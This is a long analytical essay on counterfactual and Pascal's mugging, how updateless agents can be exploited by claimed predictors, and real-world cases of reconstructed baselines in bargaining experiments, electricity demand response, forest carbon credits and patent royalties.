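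People don't seem to be good at this sort of suspicion. Barron and Fries ran a version of their experiment in which the advisor knew nothing the investor didn't, and the investor knew this. A strategic investor had little reason to listen, since the advisor had seen the same ten years of data and might earn more by misleading. Yet investors whose advisors wanted a high estimate gave higher estimates than those whose advisors wanted a low one. Barron and Fries also tried three changes meant to protect investors, and none of them brought the average investor closer to the truth. Some of these investors may have found it useful to have someone point out a pattern, but a persuader can get a biased pattern accepted in the same way.

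It would sometimes help listeners to demand a better fit from interested parties. Schwartzstein and Sunderam consider listeners who hold biased experts to a stricter test, and say their main results still hold. But how much stricter the test is matters to a particular listener. If Pat required the broker's model to explain last year's returns 15 percent better than his own does, the broker could raise his confidence only to just under 50 percent, and he wouldn't invest.

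A policy of ignoring any driver who tells her about crazy drivers before the game doesn't help Alice if the driver says nothing. The normal predictor can just dare, and the crazy type will still occur to her.

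## Can a counterparty extract payment by claiming what would have happened?

Alice can see the other driver dare, but an agent that meets Omega sees only a request for $100 and has to rely on Omega for everything else it knows about the deal. *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability*, a 2009 post, argues that even the one-half in the calculation comes from Omega's statement that the coin was fair. Nesov avoided the problem in *Counterfactual Mugging* by stipulating that everyone knows Omega to be completely honest. A commenter then claimed to be Omega, said a coin had come up tails, and asked every reader for $100. Someone replied, "I don't believe you." Disbelief may not be enough reason for an updateless agent to refuse, because paying can be the better policy even if most people who ask are lying.

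### How much honesty the deal needs

Suppose that some of the strangers who might approach the agent are genuine predictors and the rest are fakes. Let t be the ex ante share who are genuine, counted before anyone flips a coin. A genuine predictor gives a payer the prize G if the coin lands the winning way, which has probability p, and asks for c only if it doesn't. A fake flips nothing and always asks. Per stranger, the policy of paying everyone who asks is worth

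t[pG − (1 − p)c] − (1 − t)c = tp(G + c) − c,

so it is worthwhile only if

t > c/(p(G + c)).

At the standard stakes, the agent pays if at least 100/5,050 of strangers, or about one in fifty, are genuine predictors. Fakes always ask for payment, while genuine predictors ask only half the time, so at that threshold only about one request in a hundred is genuine. The agent would pay even though it was almost certain that it was being cheated.

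Not every fake offer comes from a liar, since the agent may also be mistaken about what it is hearing. When commenters on *Counterfactual Mugging* changed the demand from $100 to fifteen murders, one objected that a person who hears such an offer is more likely to have gone insane than to have met Omega.

A liar can also lower the threshold by claiming a larger prize, which it will never have to pay. Suppose the agent thinks that 1 percent of strangers are genuine. If the claimed prize is $10,000, paying is worth 0.01 × $5,050 − $100 = −$49.50, and the agent refuses. If the liar claims $1,000,000 instead, the threshold drops to 0.02 percent and paying is worth about $4,900, so the agent gives the liar $100.

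To prevent this, the agent's credence has to fall at least in proportion as the claimed prize rises. If it drops from 1 percent to 0.01 percent when the prize goes up a hundredfold, the agent still refuses. If it drops only to 0.1 percent, paying is worth about $400 and the liar succeeds.

### Pascal's mugging

Eliezer Yudkowsky described the same weakness in *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), using an example with no coin toss. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use magic powers from outside our universe to simulate and kill an enormous number of people. A prior based on simplicity gives the threat a tiny probability, but a number written in a few symbols can be large enough to far outweigh it. The expected harm therefore grows without limit as the stranger names bigger numbers.

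In Bostrom's *Pascal's mugging* (2009), a mugger who forgot his gun asks for Pascal's wallet and offers to return the next day with a multiple of its contents. Pascal gives him a 1 in 1,000 chance of being honest, so the mugger offers 2,000 times the contents. Pascal reasonably objects that the man is much less likely to return 20,000 livres than 100, and probably doesn't have that much money. The mugger then claims to have magical powers and to be able to grant any finite amount of happy life. He asks how likely it is that he has these powers and will keep any promise he makes, however extravagant. Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion. The mugger waits for this answer before offering 1,000 quadrillion happy days for a wallet worth one. The expected gain is about 99 days, so Pascal hands over the wallet.

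Pascal's mistake was to assign the same probability to every promise the mugger might make. *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* (Hiller and Hasan, 2023) has a warier Pascal compare this to a game of naming the higher number, which the second player always wins. An agent makes the same mistake if it reconstructs a single figure for "the share of predictors who are honest". It needs a separate value of t for each prize that somebody might claim. It can set all these values from the standpoint of time 0, as it would a policy, so it doesn't have to update on the claim.

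How fast credence should fall as the promised reward rises depends on the kind of reward. *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* (2010) reports that the philosopher Peter Baumann proposed such a decline, but objects that magic capable of producing a thousand happy days could presumably produce a quadrillion, so most of the doubt is about whether the magic exists at all. The objection has less force when the reward is money, because fewer strangers can spare a million dollars than ten thousand.

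*Pascal's Muggle* (2013), also by Yudkowsky, discusses a stricter rule from the economist Robin Hanson. Only a few people can ever be in a position to decide the fate of N others, so the prior probability of being one of them should be roughly proportional to 1/N. This cancels out the size of the claim, so the weight of the mugger's offer depends only on the evidence for it. But if the claim is large enough, no evidence can make it believable. In Yudkowsky's story, the mugger tears open the sky and his listener still doesn't believe him, because the listener's prior probability was one in a googolplex (a 1 followed by 10^100 zeros). Evidence can overcome the prior for smaller claims. A prior probability of 10^−68 takes about 226 bits of evidence to overcome, and human eyes send the brain roughly a million bits a second.

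Ignoring probabilities below some cutoff is easier, but the result depends on how one describes the risk. EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* notes that a 1 in 100 risk per century is also a 1 in 5.2 billion risk per minute. Someone who can influence how the agent describes a risk could therefore move a claim across the cutoff.

Planning ahead doesn't solve the problem either. *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell, 2022) describes a gang that preys on people known to maximise expected utility. Pascal decides in advance how to respond to them, and finds that the best plan is to accept every offer that will look good when he hears it. His friend Arnauld suggests allowing for errors in his estimates. Suppose half of all muggers have a 10^−16 chance of being honest and half have a 10^−20 chance, and Pascal can't tell which is which. A mugger hears his estimate and offers just enough happy days to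 make the deal look 50 percent better than break-even. If Pascal's estimate was the higher one, the offer is worth only 0.75 of a day, which is below break-even, so he should refuse. If it was the lower one, the mugger has to promise far more, and the offer is worth about 7,500 days. Pascal should therefore turn away muggers who seem more honest and pay those who seem less honest. In a more realistic model, he should divide an estimate of 10^−12 by about 225. That protects him from an offer that looks a hundred times better than break-even, but not from one that looks a thousand times better.

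Hiller and Hasan show that a schedule of probabilities that falls in proportion to the prize can still fail. Their Pascal adopts one, and the mugger replies that if he promises x days, 2^x colleagues are silently promising the same. Pascal could make the schedule steeper, but the mugger complains that Pascal is inventing probabilities to keep his wallet, and Pascal more or less admits it. Hiller and Hasan's own solution is that there may be many muggers. The mugger draws attention only to remote possibilities that reward Pascal for paying, but for each of these there is an equally remote one that rewards him for refusing, such as another stranger who gives the same bliss to anyone who turned the first one down.

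Yudkowsky had already doubted that such possibilities would cancel exactly, and with stakes this large, even a tiny difference between them determines what Pascal should do. Hiller and Hasan answer that Pascal has no reason to think either side is worth more. Their answer relies on indifference, so it has the same weakness as the lists of drivers. It seems adequate against a bare assertion, and it stops working, as it should, once the stranger produces real evidence.

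They also point out that the request is evidence against the mugger, because someone with such powers would have little need for the money. The same applies to Omega. At the standard stakes, a real predictor loses an average of $4,950 on each payer it approaches, while a fake gains $100. As the claimed terms become more generous, it gets harder to see why anyone would have offered them.

### Willingness to pay attracts fakes

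A commenter on *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* observes that if you give the mugger ten dollars, anyone in the world can take another ten from you with the same argument. So t depends on whether the agent pays. Suppose ten genuine predictors approach the agent each year. If there are no fakes, paying is worth 10 × $4,950 = $49,500 a year. Each fake costs the agent $100, so with 495 fakes a year the policy is worth nothing, and t has fallen to 10/505, the 2 percent threshold. If asking costs a fake less than $100, more will keep coming as long as the agent pays. The agent should stop paying once t falls below the threshold, so the number of fakes will tend to settle around 495 a year.

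This gives the agent a reason to lower its credence in inverse proportion to the prize. Liars can claim any prize, so if million-dollar claims were still worth paying, liars would make more of them until they weren't, which would bring the honest share of such claims down to 0.02 percent or less. When the prize G is large, the threshold c/(p(G + c)) is almost exactly inversely proportional to G, so competition among liars would produce a schedule much like the first one that Hiller and Hasan's Pascal adopts. This applies only if liars can find out that the agent pays, so an agent no liar has heard of can't rely on it.

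An agent can easily get t wrong by estimating it from the strangers it has already met. If it has always refused to pay, fakes have had little reason to approach it. If it has met ten genuine predictors and ninety fakes, it will estimate t at 10 percent, and paying will appear to be worth $405 per stranger. But once it starts paying and the news spreads, more fakes will approach it and t will fall below 10 percent. Alice made the same error about the drivers who had committed themselves only because she would give way. The reconstructed prior has to specify who would ask for payment under each policy the agent might adopt.

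An agent that allows for this may be able to keep some of the gains. Suppose a fake has to spend $20 to find the agent and make its case. If the agent pays a random selection of slightly under one in five requests, fakes can't cover their costs, so they stay away. If genuine predictors foresee this policy and award the prize with the same probability, the agent still keeps almost $9,900 a year. If asking is free, as it nearly is by email, only a payment rate of zero deters fakes.

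### Checking a claim about what didn't happen

The agent would do better if it could tell genuine predictors from fakes. Omega claims that it flipped a fair coin, that it had the prize, and that it would have given the prize to an agent that pays. Evidence for one of these claims may not support the others.

The coin is the easiest part to check. A predictor can use a public lottery draw that neither side controls and lodge its terms with a third party before the draw. But it could lodge two sets of terms, one in which the agent loses on odd numbers and one in which it loses on even numbers, and later produce only the set under which the agent lost, so the third party has to disclose everything the predictor lodged. The third party could also hold the prize, with instructions to release it if the agent wins. Nesov mentions a contract under which the agent would forfeit $1,000 for refusing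 Omega, and a predictor could sign a similar one that penalised it for withholding the prize.

A commenter on *Counterfactual Mugging* gives a more ordinary case. A company is selling $100 tickets for a $10,000 prize and has only two left. You are out, so your neighbour Bob buys one for you. It loses, and he asks for his $100 back. The other neighbours can confirm that he bought the ticket and that it had an even chance of winning, but not that he would have given you the $10,000. If a dishonest Bob would keep the prize after a win and ask for money only after a loss, paying him is the better policy when the chance that he is honest exceeds (1 − p)c/(pG), which is 1 percent here. Most people would think a neighbour at least that likely to be honest. Another commenter points out that the $100 is also an investment in your relationship with Bob, and you have no such relationship with Omega.

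Records of other people's games can help an agent check such a claim, because other people have reached the branch it did not. If a genuine predictor has visited a thousand people who would pay, it should have given about 500 of them $10,000. LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging* reports Yudkowsky's view that most people would pay if Omega were a regular part of their environment. In a footnote to *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, Demski notes that people often add a long, well-documented history of correct predictions to such thought experiments. He gives this history more weight than it usually gets, because a real agent has to learn somehow that it is in the situation described.

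A fake can build a reputation by paying some real prizes, but each $10,000 prize costs as much as a hundred payers hand over. It could spend less by paying a few small prizes and then claiming to offer a large one, so a record of prizes supports only claims of about the same size. A list of winners also doesn't show that the prizes depended on their policies. Winners never receive the request for $100, so nobody sees whether they would have paid. If Omega gave the prize to everyone whose coin landed heads, refusing would be the better policy. One could rule this out by testing Omega on computer programs whose code shows whether they would pay after tails.

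The agent can also learn from its own experience, though slowly. When t is exactly at the threshold, an agent that pays wins the prize about once in 101 meetings at the standard stakes. At that rate, a run without a prize becomes less than 5 percent likely only after about 300 meetings, by which point the agent has paid $30,000. Claiming a larger prize makes a lie harder to detect. If strangers claim a million-dollar prize, the same test takes about 30,000 meetings and $3 million.

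Even an honest Omega may have to deceive someone to make its prediction. When the coin lands heads, it might simulate the agent and tell the simulation that the coin landed tails. One version of the mugging avoids this by replacing the coin with the ten-billionth digit of π. At first nobody has enough computing power to learn anything about whether the digit is odd or even, and later everyone can calculate it. While the digit is still unknown, Omega estimates the probability r that the agent will pay $1 if the digit is odd. Once the digit is known, the agent chooses whether to pay if it is odd, and Omega pays the agent $10 with probability r if it is even. Paying is worth $4.50 on average, and Omega doesn't have to lie to the agent or to a simulation. If Omega publishes r when it makes the estimate, a losing agent can also check how likely it was to receive the $10 if the digit had been even,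 though it still has to trust that Omega would have paid.

### One lost coin, every week

Even an honest Omega can extract a lot of money from an updateless agent by asking for payment every week over the same lost coin flip. *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* describes an Omega that asks for $100 each week and explains that, if the coin had landed heads, it would have simulated the agent's response to tails and paid the agent $10,000 for each week in which the simulation gave up $100. By the agent's prior, paying has an expected value of $4,950 every week, so as long as money has constant value, an agent that pays once will keep paying forever.

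Demski expects some readers who would pay at first to feel foolish by the hundredth week. His toy analysis of bargaining between the heads and tails branches would justify stopping. In it, Omega will come five times, and the agent has $500 in each branch. The Nash bargaining solution maximises the product of the two branches' final wealth, with zero as the fallback for both.

| Times the agent pays | Wealth after heads | Wealth after tails | Product |
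|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $40,500 | $100 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | 0 |

The agent should pay twice and then refuse. Raising the prize to $1,000,000 doesn't change this, because it multiplies all the middle products by about the same factor. A liar who inflated the prize would therefore get only $200 from this agent. Demski himself calls the idea hand-wavy.

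### Lizard World

In the Lizard World example, nobody has to ask the agent for anything. If its prior gives the lizards enough weight, it refuses Omega on Earth for the sake of rewards it will never receive. An ordinary Bayesian would stop caring about the lizards once it saw that it was on Earth, but an updateless agent that sees the same thing still gives them their original weight when it compares policies.

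People who say that updateless agents pay Omega assume that nothing else in the prior interferes. Demski thinks this is a large assumption because a broad prior contains so many strange worlds. Soto's *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* likewise gives "trapped priors" as one reason updateless agents would probably do worse on average in complex environments.

In 2009, a commenter on *Counterfactual Mugging* invented a similar character, No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay Omega. Another commenter calculated that if every stranger is either Omega or No-mega and the prize is ten times the payment, paying Omega is the better policy only if No-mega's share is below 9/29, or 31 percent. At the standard stakes, the threshold is 33 percent. Someone objected that a person facing Omega knows that Omega exists and has no reason to believe in No-mega, and another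 replied that an updateless agent isn't supposed to use that knowledge. A better answer in the same thread is that even before the encounter, meeting Omega was more likely than meeting Omega while No-mega secretly watched.

That answer works when the two prizes are equal. If No-mega would have paid $1,000,000, a 0.5 percent share is enough to make refusing the better policy. An agent looking for a convenient prior could therefore justify keeping its $100 by imagining a benefactor, just as a liar could invent one to get the money.

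### Eventual learning and its price

Demski's Eventual Learning condition is meant to stop the agent from making such sacrifices forever. Let P₀ be the agent's original prior and Pₖ its beliefs after k weeks of evidence. In week n, the agent chooses the policy that is best by P_f(n), where f(n) never decreases and grows without limit. If f(n) lags ten weeks behind n, an agent that hears about the coin in week 1 pays ten times, losing $1,000 in total, and refuses from week 11 on. It also stops caring about Lizard World once P_f(n) includes its discovery that it is on Earth.

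He also considers a stronger condition, Learning-UDT, under which the agent's decisions must eventually be best by all of these priors, including the original. This keeps the agent updateless in the long run but limits which priors it can start with. A prior that gave the weekly mugging significant probability would fail the condition, because paying forever is best by P₀ but refusing is best by later priors.

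An imaginary critic in the essay rejects both conditions. An agent that obeys Eventual Learning isn't dynamically consistent, because it makes plans it can foresee abandoning. In week 1, the agent with the ten-week lag values every future payment at $4,950 but knows it will stop paying after ten weeks. Over a hundred weeks, it expects to forgo 90 × $4,950 = $445,500, so it has a strong incentive to rewrite itself as an agent that never updates. Learning-UDT avoids this problem, but the critic says it requires agents to be deluded unless reality rules out endless muggings and Lizard Worlds.

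Demski concedes for now that reality doesn't rule them out. But he replies that nobody has proved that a fully updateless agent would leave its own decision rule alone. If its prior is broad, he expects it would probably rewrite itself too, out of ignorance. The critic also assumes that the agent should trust its prior. The $445,500 is a loss only according to the agent's week 1 beliefs, and the agent may have good reason to think those beliefs were poor. This reply seems strong for Lizard World, which the agent might never have taken seriously had it known more. It is weaker for the coin, because nothing the agent learns later suggests that the coin was unfair.

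A commenter on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* would instead have the agent stay updateless about physical facts but learn about logical ones. On that view, the agent should keep paying when it loses a coin flip but eventually stop paying when the bet depends on a digit of π.

Eventual Learning also limits what a liar can get from a single invented coin. With a ten-week lag, the liar collects $1,000 and then has to stop. But the liar can come back with a new coin, and the agent will pay again unless its prior by then includes enough experience of strangers who never awarded a prize.

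## What happens when people and institutions reconstruct an earlier position?

Litigants, patent juries and carbon-credit registries all have to judge from an earlier or hypothetical standpoint when money depends on the answer. Their record is only indirect evidence about reconstructed priors, because none of them is an updateless agent and most are estimating a price or a quantity rather than a set of prior probabilities. But it shows how far people skew such judgements towards their own side, and how counterparties profit from procedures that rely on those judgements.

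### Learning one's side before or after the evidence

In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Babcock, Loewenstein, Issacharoff and colleagues gave pairs of students 27 pages of testimony, drawn from a real Texas case, in which a motorcyclist sued a car driver for $100,000 after a collision. One student in each pair played the plaintiff and the other the defendant, and both knew they had read the same pages. A Texas judge had also read them and chosen an award of $30,560, which the students didn't know. Before bargaining, each student privately guessed the award and named the settlement they thought a neutral third party would consider fair. A guess within $5,000 of the award earned a $1 bonus.

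The pair then had half an hour to settle, under terms Autor (2006) describes in the lecture notes *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*. The defendant started with $10, and every $10,000 of settlement moved one real dollar to the plaintiff. Both sides submitted bids every five minutes. If the bids overlapped, the case settled at the midpoint. If not, each side lost $5,000 in legal fees and tried again. A pair that failed six times got the judge's award, and by then each side had lost $25,000 in fees.

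The researchers told some students their roles before they read the case, and others only after they had read it and made their guesses. In the first group, plaintiffs predicted an award about $18,600 higher than defendants did, and 28 percent of pairs failed to settle. In the second, the gap was about $6,900 and 6 percent of pairs failed to settle. The $6,900 gap must be due to chance, since those students had no side to favour when they guessed.

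Earlier experiments found that pairs with very different expectations settled less often. But stubborn people might both make extreme guesses and refuse to settle, in which case the guesses wouldn't be the cause. Varying when students learn their roles deals with this objection, because stubborn students should be about equally common in both groups.

Two bargainers who cared only about their expected winnings would each lose $25,000 by holding out to the end, so at first a deal could benefit both unless the plaintiff expected at least $50,000 more than the defendant did. That limit falls by $10,000 with each failed round. A pair with a gap of $18,600 could still gain by settling in the fourth round but not in the fifth. In the sixth, refusing incurs no further fee, so no deal can benefit both if the plaintiff expects any more than the defendant does. A fairly modest bias can therefore lead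 to court if the parties spend the early rounds waiting for each other to become more realistic.

Spamann (2024) reports that Hippel and Hoeppner's *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* (2019) replicated the experiment. Practising lawyers' predictions also tend to favour their own clients. But unlike the students, lawyers choose which side to work for, as Spamann notes, so some may have taken cases they already thought were strong.

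An agent that adopts updatelessness after losing Omega's coin flip is like a student who learns the role early, because it knew its side before it began to consider what its prior should have been. According to Autor, the hypothesis behind the experiment is that it is easier to process information in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate once one has made it. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) also attributes the bias to selective evaluation of information. If that is right, an agent that recorded its odds before the flip would have some protection even if it later wanted to cheat. A late adopter can't get this protection by promising to be fair, because it can't go back and consider the evidence without knowing its side.

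The comparison fails because the students were guessing a number that somebody had already written down, and they would hear it at the end of the session. No such number exists for a reconstructed prior, at least on the normative reading, so an agent that biases the reconstruction in its own favor never learns how large the bias was.

### Listing the weaknesses in one's own case

In *Creating Convergence*, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) used the same case to test a remedy. This time, 98 MBA students bargained for points towards their grades in a negotiation class, and all of them knew their roles before reading the case. Before bargaining, half received a short note that said disputants often overlook the weaknesses in their own case and are then surprised by the ruling. The note asked them to list those weaknesses.

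| | No list | Listed own weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap in predicted awards | $21,783 | $4,676 |
| Pairs that failed to settle | 35% | 4% |
| Legal fees per pair | $27,308 | $13,478 |

With the list, a defendant was about as likely as a plaintiff to make the higher prediction. The students could evidently see the weaknesses in their cases when asked, but mostly didn't look for them otherwise.

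Merely warning people about the bias doesn't work. In earlier research by some of the same authors, disputants who learned of it expected their opponents to show it but seemed to think they were immune themselves, and they settled no more often. Babcock and colleagues also doubt that experience would teach them, since someone who keeps losing in court can always blame the judges. So an agent that knows about flattering priors may still construct one, and may use that knowledge to find fault with the other side's.

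The note may have worked partly by hinting at what the researchers wanted, as they acknowledge, but I doubt this explains much of the difference, because an explicit warning had no effect. More importantly, the remedy seems to work better on facts than on principles. In a later experiment, students played opposing counsel in a personal injury case. The same kind of prompt reduced the bias in their predictions of the court's decision, but their judgements of a fair settlement stayed biased. An agent asking what it actually believed before the flip is asking a factual question, so it could usefully list reasons why its answer might be too convenient. This may help less when it asks what it *should* have believed, which is closer to a judgement of fairness.

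### Choosing which past counts

People can also favour themselves by choosing between respectable principles. In a 1979 experiment by David Messick and Keith Sentis, which Babcock and colleagues describe, participants judged how much someone should get for ten hours' work when another person had earned $25 for seven. Equal hourly pay gives $35.71 and equal total pay gives $25, and any figure in that range is easy to defend. On average, participants wanted $35.24 when they imagined that they had worked the ten hours, but thought $30.29 was fair when the other person had.

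Real negotiators have a similar choice when they decide whom to compare themselves with. Teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania argue about pay by pointing to comparable districts, and a survey asked both sides which districts they considered comparable. Babcock and Loewenstein take the results as evidence of the same bias outside the laboratory. Autor warns that negotiators may have strategically named convenient districts they didn't believe were comparable, and that something else might explain both the lists and the strikes. The difference between strategy and belief hardly matters to a counterparty, because a strategic list distorts a reconstruction as much as a sincere one.

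*The pernicious role of asymmetric history in negotiations* (Dezső, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2015) describes an experiment that created disagreement about how far back a comparison should go. Pairs of people in Budapest answered trivia questions and earned money for the pair with each correct answer. Some pairs split the first round's earnings equally. In the others, the higher scorer took everything, with ties broken at random. The questions were mostly either easy for everyone or so hard that the result was largely luck. Each pair then answered new questions and had to agree on how to divide the new earnings. If their demands together still exceeded the total in the second round of bargaining, they lost a fifth of the money and the rest was divided at random.

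Pairs in which one person had taken everything reached agreement less often than pairs that had split equally. But losers reached agreement more often when matched with a winner from another pair than when facing the person who had won at their expense. Dezső and colleagues conclude that losers treated the first round as relevant and wanted compensation, while winners treated it as over. In this report's terms, the loser wants to divide the money from a standpoint before the first quiz, and the winner wants to start after it. In the first experiment, partners could exchange only numbers, so neither could have talked the other into an extreme position.

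The result could also arise if losers were simply annoyed with the person who had their money. They could be just as angry even though that person hadn't chosen the rule, which makes the anger less reasonable. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people disagree about which past counts than that self-interest distorts their beliefs about it. Dezső and colleagues also cite two studies in which people did not adopt whichever view of fairness suited them, one on bargaining over a joint product and one on a person dividing money alone. Both situations were simpler than a lawsuit with 27 pages of testimony. The bias seems to require some complexity, and reconstructing a prior involves plenty of it.

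### Choosing before one knows one's position

The philosopher John Rawls proposed choosing principles of justice from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing one's place in society. This resembles an updateless agent's choice of policy, except that the person behind the veil really doesn't know how things will turn out. Rawls expected people to still endorse their choice after the veil was lifted. Weidinger, McKee and colleagues tested this in five online studies with 2,508 participants (*Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, 2023).

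Each participant harvested trees in a group of four, with some members in rich fields and some in poor ones. The other three members were bots, though most participants believed they were people. The participant chose whether an AI assistant would help whoever was worst off or collect as many trees as possible, which in practice meant helping those who already had the best fields. Some participants made this choice without knowing which field they had. In the second study, which had 890 participants, their odds of choosing to help the worst-off were 2.6 times those of participants who knew their field.

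After the harvest, the researchers randomly gave everyone a new position and asked whether they would choose the same principle again. The interesting participants are those whose principle had helped them the first time but would not help them now. Among participants who had chosen to help the worst-off and now had a good field, 66 percent of those who had chosen behind the veil kept to their choice, compared with 30 percent of those who had known their position. Among those who had chosen the biggest harvest and now had a poor field, the figures were 29 and 33 percent.

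The 36-point difference probably overstates how firmly a choice behind the veil binds people. Someone who knew they had a poor field may have chosen to help the worst-off only to get the help, and would then switch after moving to a good field. People behind the veil couldn't have chosen that principle to benefit a position they knew they had, so the two groups may have contained different proportions of opportunists from the start. Weidinger and colleagues find that people behind the veil who mentioned fairness in explaining their choice were more likely to keep to it, which fits both a binding effect and an initial difference between the groups.

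Among participants who chose behind the veil of ignorance to help the worst-off, a third abandoned that principle when it stopped helping them. Most of those who chose the biggest harvest abandoned their principle too, whether or not they had known their position when they chose. So an honest choice made in advance doesn't guarantee that a person will honour it later, and what they chose seems to matter as well as when they chose it.

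The veil's effect also depended on how the principles were described. When the fifth study replaced the descriptions of the two principles with "Principle A" and "Principle B" but still showed charts of the harvests, the veil had no reliable effect on participants' choices. In the fourth study, participants knew that the others were bots, and the veil still affected their first choice but not whether they kept to it. Both studies had about 250 participants or fewer, so they could easily have missed a moderate effect. If the fifth study's result is right, though, someone who controls the labels can weaken the veil's effect without telling participants their own positions.

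A late adopter is more like the participants who knew their field. It can imagine not knowing how the coin landed, but the participants in these studies were either ignorant or informed, and none had to imagine ignorance.

### Paying for electricity that nobody used

Some institutions have to pay according to what would have happened otherwise, and the people they pay know the formula. Here the institution reconstructs and the recipient is the counterparty. Electricity "demand response" is the simplest case. When power is scarce, a grid operator can pay a factory to use less of it, which is often cheaper than paying a power station to produce more. The payment depends on the factory's baseline, an estimate of what it would have used without the programme:

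payment = price × (baseline − actual use).

The meter records actual use, but the operator has to estimate the baseline, usually from the factory's use on earlier days, which the factory also controls.

In 2007, New England's grid operator paid participants to cut their power use below a baseline, which it first set from their average use over five business days. Later updates to the baseline excluded any day when the operator had accepted the participant's offer to cut back. A factory that priced its offers low enough could have one accepted nearly every day and so keep its first baseline for months. Rumford Paper Company, a Maine mill that could generate some of its own power, ran its generation below normal during the baseline days and bought more from the grid. It then returned to normal generation and collected payments for the apparent reduction. Under a 2013 settlement with the Federal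 Energy Regulatory Commission, which regulates US wholesale power markets, Rumford gave back about $2.8 million and paid a $10 million penalty. The commission ordered another Maine mill, Lincoln Paper and Tissue, to give back about $379,000 and pay a $5 million penalty for similar conduct.

A mill can profit by inflating its baseline. Suppose it needs 50 megawatts, and normally generates 40 and buys 10 from the grid. For five days it generates only 20 and buys 30, so its baseline is 30. It then goes back to buying 10 and claims a reduction of 20 megawatts. If the programme runs ten hours a day and pays $60 per megawatt-hour, the mill receives $12,000 a day for operating as it normally does. If the extra grid power cost it $30 per megawatt-hour more than generating its own, the five days cost $30,000, which it recovers on the third day of payments.

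In 2008 the operator changed its rules so that it would no longer accept the cheapest offers almost automatically, and baselines could catch up with normal use. The frozen baseline works much like a time 0 that never moves, while the change resembles the lagging prior of Demski's Eventual Learning and has a similar drawback. If a factory really cuts its use every day, a baseline that tracks its meter readings will fall too, and the operator will stop paying for a reduction that is still happening.

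A factory can also profit without changing how it runs its generators. Suppose it uses 8 or 12 megawatts with equal probability, depending on its orders, so its baseline is set at the average of 10. If it offers reductions only on days when it knows it will use 8, it gets paid for 2 megawatts each time without reducing anything. The baseline is accurate on average but 2 megawatts too high on the days the factory picks. An agent that reconstructs its prior without bias has the same problem if a counterparty chooses when to ask for payment.

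The regulator was in a much better position than such an agent because engineers can work out a mill's normal load from fuel records and production logs. The commission could demand those records years later and take the money back. An agent that has paid a false Omega has no records of the branch that never happened and nobody to appeal to.

### Crediting forests that were never at risk

Even the records may not show how many forest carbon credits a project should sell. A project that protects a forest sells one credit for each tonne of carbon dioxide it keeps out of the air. To calculate this, the project estimates how much forest would have disappeared without it and subtracts the actual loss. Under the older rules, developers made this estimate themselves, typically by choosing a reference region and projecting its past deforestation forward.

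Suppose a forest project covers 100,000 hectares and loses 500 of them in a year. If similar forests without a project lose 0.6 percent a year, the project has saved 100 hectares. If the developer instead picks a comparison region that lost 2 percent a year, it can claim to have saved 1,500 hectares and receive fifteen times as many credits, even though every figure in the claim may be correct. The buyer has little reason to object, since it wants cheap credits and can't observe how much forest would have been lost without the project.

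Thales West and colleagues (2020) used synthetic control to examine twelve projects in the Brazilian Amazon. For each project, they combined unprotected areas into a comparison whose earlier deforestation matched the project's, then tracked later deforestation in those areas. The projects' baselines consistently assumed more deforestation than occurred in the comparison areas. West and colleagues attributed part of the gap to Brazil's success in reducing deforestation across the Amazon in the same period. A developer could have honestly projected past deforestation forward and still claimed credit for what the government did. The historical reading of a prior carries the same risk of crediting someone for a change they didn't cause.

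In 2023 West and colleagues extended the analysis to 26 projects in six countries and found that most hadn't significantly reduced deforestation. For the 18 projects with enough information, developers had expected up to 89 million credits by 2020. West and colleagues estimated that about 5.4 million of these, or 6 percent, represented real reductions. Buyers had already used at least 14.6 million credits from these projects to offset their emissions.

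Verra, which certified most such projects, disputed the comparison areas, as did some forest scientists. They have a point, because a synthetic control is also a reconstruction, and researchers have to choose which forests go into it. But West and colleagues didn't earn more credits by choosing one forest over another, so their errors are less likely to lean in one direction. I trust the exact 6 percent less than the broader finding that developers claimed far too much.

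Later in 2023, Verra adopted a method under which developers no longer set their own baselines. It forecasts deforestation for a whole jurisdiction, such as a state, and divides the total among areas according to their risk. Developers can still argue about the risk map, but if one area gets a larger share, another must get less. Under the old rules, each developer could claim that its project was in the most threatened part of the forest, and the claims could add up to more deforestation than expected for the whole region.

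A reconstructing agent could copy part of this by using one prior for all its dealings. If it says heads was unlikely when Omega asks for money, it must say the same when somebody offers it a share of what it would have won. This rule would expose an agent that changes its odds from one deal to the next. It doesn't help much with an agent that has only one deal, and it provides no equivalent of the similar forests West and colleagues had, where the other branch actually happened.

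### Patent damages and the imaginary negotiation

US patent law comes closest to explicitly requiring a reconstructed prior. If a company uses someone's invention without permission, the patent owner is entitled to at least a reasonable royalty. To set it, courts commonly ask what the two sides would have agreed to if they had negotiated a licence just before the infringement began. *Georgia-Pacific v. United States Plywood*, a 1970 decision, lists fifteen considerations, including earlier licences, the product's profitability and this imaginary negotiation.

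Courts assume that both negotiators in the story accept that the patent is valid and that the product infringes it. Real negotiators wouldn't be sure of either, and a company that thought the patent had an even chance of surviving in court might pay half of what it would pay for one that was certain to survive. A licence from the time can therefore be a poor guide to the imaginary price, even if it covers the same patent. As with Omega's request, someone has to decide which knowledge to remove and which to keep.

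The Supreme Court also allowed courts to consider later events in *Sinclair Refining v. Jenkins Petroleum*, a 1933 case over an oil-refining invention, and called experience "a book of wisdom". Suppose that at the time of the imaginary negotiation both companies expected a product to sell a million units, and it sold ten million. At 50 cents a unit, a lump-sum licence would have cost $500,000 based on the forecast and $5 million based on actual sales. The patent owner therefore has a strong incentive to argue for using later events when the product succeeds, and the infringer does when it fails. The parties' dispute over the 90/10 division raised the same question of whether the outcome may help to decide what the odds had been.

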